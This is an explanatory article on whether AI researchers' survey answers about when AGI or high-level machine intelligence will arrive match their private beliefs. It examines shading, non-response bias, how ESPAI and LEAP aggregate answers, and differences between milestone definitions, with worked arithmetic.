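# Do AI researchers' timeline surveys reflect what they privately believe?

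## Private estimates, survey answers and public statements

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every job that people now do. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about their timelines since at least 2009, and journalists and policy analysts quote the results. One long-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016.

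The survey dates are later than those some people close to the technology give elsewhere. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the researchers who took ESPAI in 2023 collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has also put it at two to three years away.

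People who speak in confidence also seem to give early dates. On The Ezra Klein Show (*The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, 2025), the journalist Ezra Klein said that people from AI laboratories and government had for months been telling him, independently of one another, that AGI was two or three years off. Many of them had earlier expected it to take five, ten or fifteen years. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted the forecasts of three company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, with those of an expert panel. There is no obvious way to tell which of these sources best reflects what AI researchers really expect.

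### Three kinds of estimate

The question is hard to answer partly because "timeline" can mean a private estimate, a survey answer or a public statement. A private estimate is the timeline a person would act on or tell someone they trust. Outsiders almost never see it directly, but it may show in decisions, such as whether a student starts a six-year doctorate or whether a professor drops a line of research that machines may soon take over.

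A survey answer is the timeline a person gives on a questionnaire, usually in confidence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), for example, provides all its responses in anonymized form.

A public statement is a timeline a person gives under their own name, knowing that employers, investors and rivals may read it. Employees as well as chief executives make them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

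Some remarks fall between private estimates and public statements. Klein's callers spoke to him privately, but he is a well-known journalist and they wanted to convey urgency, so what they told him may differ slightly from what they would tell a spouse.

Private estimates, survey answers and public statements can all differ, and a gap between any two is a separate finding. Suppose a computer scientist privately expects machines to match people at everything by 2033, writes 2045 on a questionnaire, and tells a newspaper 2070. The twelve years between her private estimate and her survey answer would mean that the survey had failed to capture what she thinks. The further twenty-five years between her survey answer and her newspaper statement would show only that she speaks differently with her name attached. Either gap can exist without the other. If she had written 2033 on the questionnaire,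 her survey answer would match her belief and only her newspaper statement would be misleading. If she had given 2045 to both, outsiders would see two matching answers and could take that as confirmation, even though neither matched her belief.

To find a gap between what researchers say privately and what they say in surveys or in public, we need to compare the same people in two settings, or two groups that differ only in who is listening. The comparisons that make the puzzle striking instead set an essay by Hassabis, or what callers told one journalist, against the pooled answers of thousands of other people. Hassabis may believe exactly what he wrote, and every survey respondent may also have answered honestly.

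### What the dates refer to

Surveyors usually summarize answers with a median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. If five neighbours guess that a kitchen renovation will take 3, 4, 6, 12 and 40 weeks, the median is 6. It would still be 6 if the highest guess were 400.

Timelines add a complication, because respondents give probabilities as well as years. A person's own median year is the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance, and a survey then has to combine many such people. For its headline dates, AI Impacts takes the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent supplies and fits a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution). Call this curve $F_i(t)$, the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone by year $t$. The aggregate forecast is the average of the curves,

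$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half. People often call that date a median, but it reacts differently when somebody adjusts an answer. The gloomiest neighbour could not move the middle guess. A respondent whose own 50% year is 2070, however, might still give a 30% chance by 2047. If she cuts that to 10% in order to look sober, the average curve drops slightly at 2047 and the headline date moves later.

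The 2047 forecast is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". ESPAI told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used the term more loosely, for a machine that could carry out most professions about as well as a typical person.

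Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For a plumber, that means the entire job, including finding the leak, crawling under the floor and agreeing a price with the owner. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, HLMI and FAOL ought to arrive at about the same time. ESPAI respondents nevertheless put FAOL at 2116, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why.

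Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Roughly, it means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and Hassabis uses it for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives the panel's more exact definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). There, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

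A machine could satisfy LEAP's definition of AGI if it did all office work at the level of the best professionals, from drafting contracts and repairing accounts to learning another country's insurance claims rules within a month. It could meet that definition without being able to carry a box upstairs, and while costing more than a human employee. Either limitation would disqualify it as HLMI. A person can therefore expect AGI in 2030 and HLMI in 2047 without contradiction.

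### Four explanations of a gap

If researchers' survey answers still differ from what they, or people much like them, say in other settings, there are at least four possible reasons, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

Respondents may be shading, meaning they hold one estimate and report another to protect their reputation. If so, their answers should depend on who could see them. The same people should give different dates under their own names than under a strong guarantee of secrecy, and the difference should be largest among those with the most to lose, such as a young researcher awaiting a tenure decision. Respondents' career choices should fit the date they privately believe better than the one they report. Answers might also jump when a respected figure makes an embarrassing view acceptable, but this would be weak evidence of shading, because respected figures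 also change people's minds.

Or respondents may never have formed a private estimate. A specialist in image compression can publish for years without asking when machines will do all human work, then answer a questionnaire with a date based on whatever comes to mind. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, raises the possibility that respondents are not thinking about the questions carefully. Answers made up on the spot should vary with the wording and order of the questions, contradict each other within a single questionnaire, and change if someone asks again a month later. A promise of secrecy should make little difference. If this explanation is right for many respondents, it makes less sense to ask whether surveys reveal private beliefs, since these respondents have no settled belief to reveal. Grace and colleagues caution that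 their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general skill at forecasting, but that is a different problem, because a poor forecaster can still hold a firm view and report it honestly.

A survey can mislead even if every respondent is candid and has a settled view, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If so, people who reply at once should give different dates from those who reply only after reminders or for a fee. Surveys that recruit in different ways should disagree, and reweighting a sample to resemble the whole field should move its median. Each respondent, however, would give the same date in private as in the survey. The other sources also have this problem, perhaps more severely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers on condition of anonymity.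 Some from the leading laboratories said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join those laboratories. Early dates from inside the laboratories could therefore reflect who chose to work there.

The remaining possibility is that the questions are about different things. If so, the gap should shrink as the definitions converge, and the more demanding milestone should always get the later date. Such mismatches are easy to miss. Gizmodo reported one LEAP result as the probability that experts gave to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had instead asked panelists to forecast their colleagues' opinions, as the percentage of the panel that would pick that scenario at the end of 2030. The institute later revised both its report and its announcement,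 *Introducing LEAP*. In 2026, it similarly asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks that colleagues will take five more years to agree that it exists, should answer 2040.

The long delay between HLMI and FAOL is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since the two definitions leave little room for a gap. The explanation could still be right if respondents read the definitions differently from how the surveyors meant them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a careful review, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although ESPAI explicitly asked about feasibility alone. Respondents in a hurry could have read the question the same way.

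More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A researcher with only a vague estimate ("the 2030s, maybe, or the 2040s") may give whichever end of the range sounds more respectable, without consciously deceiving anyone. The answer would then depend on both the question's wording and how confidential the survey is, and it would be hard to say how much of the change counts as shading.

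### Pressure toward later and earlier dates

The wish to look credible can push researchers' statements in different directions. The familiar pressure is to avoid sounding alarmist. Müller and Bostrom observed that some circles ignored the prospect of highly capable machines or considered it science fiction, which gives researchers in those circles a reason to name a late date or none. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks getting a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" in academic circles. A researcher at an AI company said that such talk could cost academics their funding. Neither remark is direct evidence about timelines, and the one about funding comes from someone outside academia. Expressing doubt can also make a researcher look knowledgeable. One professor in the same interviews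 called scepticism a cultural thing in academia, where people who do not criticize seem not to know enough.

In other settings, a researcher may gain from sounding bold. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that marketing may partly motivate some of the boldest claims about AI. Sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly said that laboratories have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Individuals can have an incentive too, since a job applicant may want to sound as confident as the managers who will interview her. There are also motives other than money for forecasting an early date. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presented Hassabis's essay as a call for regulation, which would be more urgent if AGI is close. But he may be sincere. He writes that he has spent his whole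 life working on AGI, and conviction could explain both his career and his forecast.

Because researchers face different pressures, the median survey answer can match the median of their private estimates even when most individual answers are inaccurate. Suppose researchers want to seem neither alarmist nor naive. Those who privately expect HLMI in 2030 write 2040, those who expect it in 2080 write 2060, and a few who expect it in 2050 write 2050. Almost everyone has moved their answer toward the middle, which narrows the spread but leaves the median at 2050.

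## What the surveys of AI researchers report

The oldest well-known poll of AI timelines dates from 1972. The British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. They chose from bands of years, and the median answer was about 50 years, or roughly 2022.

Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups a similar question: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies.

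For ESPAI in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed a different group, researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the results. Grace (2025), who led the survey, notes in *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world that year. That attention partly explains why ESPAI's dates appear so often in the press.

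In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 165 people at three AI conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers from much the same population as ESPAI 2016 for *Forecasting AI Progress*. AI Impacts then ran ESPAI again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been polling the LEAP panel since the summer of 2025.

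The table shows the year by which each survey's respondents, taken together, gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. Michie's survey is an exception, since he asked for a date without a probability. The surveys from before 2025 show what was written then by researchers whose views may well have changed since.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Respondents | Milestone | Median year | Status |
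|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 | History |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Four groups of AI experts | 170 | Most professions, about as well as a typical person | 2040 | History |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | History |
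| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 165 | 99% of the tasks people do for pay | 2068 | History |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | History |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | HLMI | 2060 | History |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | History |
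| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | HLMI | No year in AI Impacts' summary | History |
| LEAP Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists | At least 264, including superforecasters | AGI: non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 | Current |

The answers to the 2024 round of ESPAI were already old when they were published. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the fieldwork to December 2024. At the end of October 2025, Grace was still promising the results "soon", and they appeared in 2026. AI Impacts followed its usual design, asking people who had published at leading AI venues about the pace of progress and its likely consequences.

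The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". That suggests the forecast dates moved earlier again, but the summary gives no HLMI year, so it is hard to tell by how much. AI Impacts also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, argues that AI has since progressed faster than almost every group of forecasters expected. If he is right, the same 1,580 researchers might well give different answers today.

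### Similar dates for different milestones

In the column of years, only the ESPAI rows come close to showing one opinion changing over time. AI Impacts kept almost all of its questions identical from round to round, and in 2016 and 2022 it recruited from the same two conferences, so 2061 and 2060 are a fair comparison. The 2023 round is a little less comparable because Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) widened the population from two venues to six. Its date was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey taken about sixteen months before.

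The 2019 result also came out at 2060, but it isn't directly comparable to the others. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. They used it to mean "human-level" machine intelligence, which requires machines to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, whereas ESPAI's "high-level" machine intelligence requires every task. One would expect the easier milestone to come first, so two groups who both give 2060 probably disagree slightly.

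Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about two similar milestones. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, which is 2043 and 2068 counting from 2018. Although the dates are 25 years apart, a journalist could honestly report either as the year when AI researchers expect machines to do nearly all human work.

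A survey's result also depends on who answers it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from the AGI conferences gave a median of 2040, those from the philosophy conference 2048, and both the Greek association and the most-cited authors 2050. The overall median was also 2040, and the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. If more of the most-cited authors had replied, the overall median could easily have been 2045 or later.

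People also tend to omit a condition in the question when they quote the result. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI includes the same instruction. A respondent who expects a world war or a long ban on AI research in the 2030s should therefore leave those expectations out of her answer. Even if she answers honestly, the private estimate she would use to plan her career may be later than the date she gives.

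### How ESPAI gets one year from many answers

Müller and Bostrom reported the median of respondents' 50% years, which was 2040, rather than the mean, which was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and in a sample of 170, one person changing their answer from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 17 years but hardly change the median. Answers of "never" can also be counted in a median, by placing them at the late end of the list, but can't be included in a mean.

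AI Impacts instead fits a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. For 2023 it had fewer curves than the size of the survey suggests, because some respondents were asked about occupations rather than HLMI. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a figure of 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question.

The fitting step already changes some answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, while each respondent supplies three points. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58, a gamma curve can match her answers almost perfectly. If she instead puts the 90% point at 300 years, because she suspects that some kinds of human work will take centuries to automate, the gamma curve that passes through her first two answers reaches practically 100% long before year 300,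 so no gamma curve can match all three.

AI Impacts also has to estimate answers that respondents don't give. Some respondents assign probabilities to fixed years, and if the highest probability a person gives is 30%, her 50% year comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never arrive.

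Then comes the averaging, which has less obvious effects. Take two researchers, Mara and Jonas. Mara's median for HLMI is 10 years from now and Jonas's is 100. To keep the algebra short, let both have exponential curves, which are the simplest kind of gamma curve. Mara's probability that HLMI arrives within $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/10}$, and Jonas's is $1-2^{-t/100}$. The average reaches one half when

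$$\frac{\left(1-2^{-t/10}\right)+\left(1-2^{-t/100}\right)}{2}=\frac{1}{2},$$

which simplifies to

$$2^{-t/10}+2^{-t/100}=1.$$

The solution is about $t=26$, while the midpoint of their two medians is 55 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% so early because Mara's probability rises mostly in the first few decades, when Jonas's has barely moved. By year 26 hers is about 84% and his is about 16%, which average to 50%. That year is the even-odds date for an outsider who has no idea which of the two to trust and gives each half the weight, but not for Mara or Jonas.

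The arithmetic is the same if Mara stands for half of a whole field and Jonas for the other half, so the example can also show what happens when respondents shade their answers. If everyone in Mara's half is afraid of sounding alarmist and writes 20 years instead of 10, the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 41 years instead of 26. If Mara's half answers honestly but Jonas's half exaggerates, writing 200 years instead of 100, the crossing moves only to about 32 years. Adding 10 years to the early forecasts therefore delays the published date by more than twice as much as adding 100 years to the late ones.

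A real sample has thousands of people spread between these extremes, so the effect would be smaller, but its direction seems right in general. When opinion divides this sharply, an ESPAI-style date depends heavily on what people with short timelines are willing to write down, and they presumably have the most reason to fear being called crackpots.

### Reanalyses of the 2023 answers

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers from ESPAI 2023. He separated the analysis into the two steps above, fitting and aggregating, and pointed out that each involves judgement calls that the published curve does not show.

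Adamczewski also pooled the answers to the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), which AI Impacts had reported as separate results nearly seventy years apart. He treated both as asking when machines could do all human work. Because more people had received the tasks question, he resampled the occupation answers to give the two equal weight.

His suggested summary is that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The familiar headline is that the experts collectively give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Both summaries are based on the same answers from the same respondents, but the probability for almost the same year is 20% in his and 50% in the headline.

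Pooling accounts for some of this, since the occupation question drew much later dates. The rest probably comes from reporting the median expert's probability, where AI Impacts reports the average. The two differ a lot when people disagree as widely as these respondents did. Adamczewski found that, for 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 20%, 60% and 95%, their median would be 20% but their average would be about 35%, because the high answers raise the average and no answer can go below 0% to offset them.

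The better summary depends on the use. A government that wants one probability for planning, and can't tell good forecasters from bad ones, has some reason to average. For the question of whether researchers report what they believe, the typical respondent seems more relevant, and the spread of answers more relevant still. Some respondents consider automation by the late 2040s nearly impossible, and others consider it more likely than not. The statement "AI researchers expect HLMI in 2047" would therefore be misleading, because it suggests a shared view that someone might privately doubt. There is little consensus for a researcher who privately expects HLMI in 2032 to disagree with.

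Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on the original 2023 survey, published another reanalysis on the AI Impacts blog in December 2024, with new charts and open-source code. Because the individual answers are also public, readers can now replace the gamma curve with another curve, or the average with a median, and see how far the date moves. But if respondents changed their estimates before writing them down, no reanalysis can recover what they privately believed.

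### The LEAP forecast of 2050

The most recent row of the table needs the most care because its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year they expected it if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

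So 2050 is a conditional median. It leaves out the 20% chance that the century ends without AGI, and putting that back makes the date later. If $G(t)$ is the probability of AGI by year $t$ given that it comes before 2100, the plain probability is $0.8\,G(t)$. This reaches 50% when

$$G(t)=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625.$$

In the experts' figures, $G$ is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Linear interpolation gives 62.5% halfway between those years, in 2057 or 2058. The same adjustment lowers the 25% chance by 2039 to 20%.

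The 2057 figure is approximate because the line between the two points is probably not straight. If the chance per year is falling by the 2050s, the true crossing comes a little before 2057. A more serious problem is that the institute took the median of each answer separately. The median panelist on whether AGI will happen may not be the median panelist on when, and panelists who doubt that AGI will come at all may also be those who would date it late. Finding the exact year would require the individual answers. Still, the later 2050s is a much better estimate than 2050 of the date by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived.

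Even that date refers to when the panel itself would agree that AGI exists, which may be some years after AGI arrives. The institute's write-up also defines the milestone in two ways, which adds a small uncertainty. In the main text, the system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it has to beat "the top human performance".

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are close mostly by accident. LEAP's milestone is easier, which should make its date earlier, but its respondents have to wait for their colleagues to agree and can take wars, bans and plain failure into account, which pushes the date later. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, while ESPAI recruits people who have published AI papers. The two figures therefore don't show that expert opinion stayed the same between 2023 and 2026.

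The same wave of the survey allows a rough check on whether the experts meant their AGI answers, because the institute also asked how AI would rank among technologies by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These answers are consistent with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That doesn't prove the experts were sincere, since a person can shade two answers in the same direction. Panel members also don't always think for long about their forecasts. Todd, who joined in August 2025, describes the ones he made there as "formal (if rushed)".

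### Surveys that do not give a timeline

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research, along with a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In one of the best-known recent results, 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The question did not ask when AGI would arrive, though commentators often cite the figure as evidence that three quarters of experts believe it is far away.

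The question was about methods, so the 76% figure doesn't measure timelines. A researcher who doubts today's methods can easily expect AGI sooner than one who trusts them. For example, someone in the 76% might think that today's methods will stall, but that somebody will find the missing idea by 2030 and build AGI by 2032. A colleague who thinks more computing power is enough would be in the minority, even if he expects the necessary power stations and chip factories to take until 2060, which makes his timeline 28 years longer.

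Respondents could also interpret the phrase "current approaches" differently. In a March 2025 piece on AGI, Todd listed four drivers of progress: training on huge amounts of data, training by reward, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. A respondent thinking only of the first could confidently reject scaling, while one who counted all four might hesitate, even if both expected the same developments in the same years.

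The AAAI result is still good evidence that many academics did not share the leading laboratories' confidence in their own methods. It may also be indirect evidence about timelines, since a person who thinks an idea is missing has to allow time for someone to find it, but respondents were not asked how much time.

In one of two surveys of attitudes reported in 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such sample so far. They wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" represents what researchers in general think. That question is close to the concern behind the timeline surveys, but opinions about benefits and worries cannot be converted into timeline estimates.

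*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Some of them surely expect AGI soon, but a researcher could also want a halt because she objects to what existing systems are doing to schools or elections, even if she thinks AGI is a century off.

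## Who answers and who does not

Non-response bias can make a survey misrepresent a group even if everyone who responds answers honestly. Suppose a department has 100 researchers, 20 of whom expect HLMI by 2040. If ten of those 20 complete a questionnaire about the future of AI, but only ten of the other 80 do, half of the responses will give 2040 or earlier, although only a fifth of the department holds that view.

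Nonresponse biases a survey when people's opinions about AI affect whether they reply. If people ignore an invitation because they are busy or because it landed in a spam folder, even a small sample can represent the field well. The response rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how large the bias is.

Most researchers invited to take ESPAI don't respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 21% response rate among the 1,634 authors contacted in 2016. The rate fell to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues consider this normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's response rates are therefore fairly typical of large surveys, but its results could still be biased.

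### How ESPAI recruits

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people responded.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk. But it still gave some clues, because it linked to earlier rounds of the survey and carried some of the surveyors' names and affiliations. In a pilot, the team offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and another group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then made everyone the same offer, and sent at least four reminders. Payment can also reduce bias, because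 it gives researchers with no interest in the subject some reason to spend a quarter of an hour on the survey.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher.

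*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 524 of the 2,652 authors contacted for the 2019 survey replied, a rate of 20%, but 214 of them did not answer the forecasting questions. After further exclusions, 296 people remained, or 11% of those contacted. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, so not all of the 214 were unwilling to forecast. Some may have been, possibly because they had no date in mind.

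### The people ESPAI misses

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see who was missing from the 2023 survey. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and women at about 66%. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

These gaps affect the HLMI date only if the missing groups hold different views about it. Women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Citation counts had no significant effect on the date, but that comparison used four groups of about 50 to 60 people each, so it could easily have missed a difference of several years.

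Timelines differed clearly only by where respondents took their first degree. Those who took it in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace writes that this group responded at only 84% of the base rate, which suggests that a fuller sample would include more of them and give an earlier date.

The correction seems to be small. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624, or 39%, had studied in Asia. If they replied at 84% of the base rate, their share of the invited population was about

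$$\frac{0.39}{0.84}\approx 0.46.$$

Respondents with a first degree from Asia differ from the rest by 11 years. Giving them seven more percentage points of weight would move the average roughly 0.8 years earlier ($0.07\times 11\approx 0.8$), changing ESPAI's 2047 to 2046. This is approximate, because averaged probability curves don't shift exactly as averaged dates do. Grace and colleagues also describe the 84% as the rate for "people in Asia", who are not quite the same group as people with a first degree from there.

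The regional difference was much larger in earlier surveys. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In the 2019 survey, timelines were 49% shorter among respondents educated in Asia than among those educated in North America. None of these surveys explains why. Researchers who studied in Asia may expect faster progress, or an early date may sound less eccentric among their colleagues, in which case part of the difference would come from what people are willing to write down.

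ESPAI draws its invitation list from published papers, so it leaves out researchers at companies that keep their work secret, including some of the people closest to the most advanced systems. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't reveal this gap, because both groups come from the same list.

### What the other 85% might think

The demographic checks cover only traits that the surveyors could look up. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how little a survey establishes if one assumes nothing about the people who stayed silent. Let $r$ be the response rate, $p$ the share of respondents who expect HLMI by 2047, and $q$ the share of non-respondents who do. The share in the whole population is

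$$s = rp+(1-r)q.$$

Suppose 15% answer and half of them expect HLMI by 2047. Then

$$s=0.15\times 0.5+0.85\,q=0.075+0.85\,q.$$

The value of $s$ can range from 7.5%, if no non-respondent expects HLMI by then, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The width of this range is always $1-r$, here 85 percentage points, so sending the survey to ten times as many people would not narrow it unless a larger proportion replied. Since more than half of the population did not reply, the replies also put no limit on the true median date, which could be next year or never.

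Dominitz and Manski apply the same reasoning to a 2024 US election poll with a response rate of 1.4%. The conventional estimate of Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was 54.4%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

People who didn't answer ESPAI shouldn't all be counted as doubting that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2047, just as election polls don't count everyone who didn't respond as opposing a candidate. For the true share of researchers who expected HLMI by 2047 to be 7.5%, all of them would have had to reply, along with only 8% of everyone else. A vague email and an offer of $50 are very unlikely to have separated the two groups so completely.

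A milder case is more realistic. If 40% of non-respondents expect HLMI by 2047, the share in the whole population is $0.075+0.85\times 0.4=41.5\%$. The response rate would then be about 18% among people who expect HLMI by 2047 and 13% among the rest, a ratio of 1.4. The demographic gaps in response rates in 2023 were about that large, so a hidden gap this large is quite possible. The gap could also be in the opposite direction, and if 60% of non-respondents expect HLMI by 2047, the overall share is 58.5%.

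The same arithmetic applies to the average probability behind ESPAI's headline date. The aggregate forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two points a year. If the true figure for 2047 were 41.5%, the forecast would take at least four more years to reach 50%, assuming it rises no faster after 2047 than before. This delay is several times the size of the correction for place of first degree, and in the opposite direction.

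Reweighting can't settle the matter, because it also relies on an assumption about people who didn't reply. The calculation above assumes that Asian-educated researchers who ignored the email thought like those who answered it. Dominitz and Manski show that, without some such assumption, background data don't narrow the worst-case range. Pollsters can check their past methods against election results, but the arrival of HLMI would show only whose forecasts were right, not what the people who ignored the 2023 invitation had expected.

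### The charge that ESPAI leans toward alarm

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported researchers' complaints that the survey was biased toward alarm. Some objected to the funding of AI Impacts, which had received money from Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence.

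Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read them and declined to take part. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would eventually be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

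Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also didn't reply to her invitation, in her case because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected the survey would therefore attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

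Dietterich refused because of his opinions about the subject, and refusals of that kind can bias a survey. If many people who doubt that HLMI is coming refuse for the same reason, ESPAI's date will be too early. Mitchell's reason for not replying was unrelated to timelines, but the busy people who share it may still have different timelines from other researchers.

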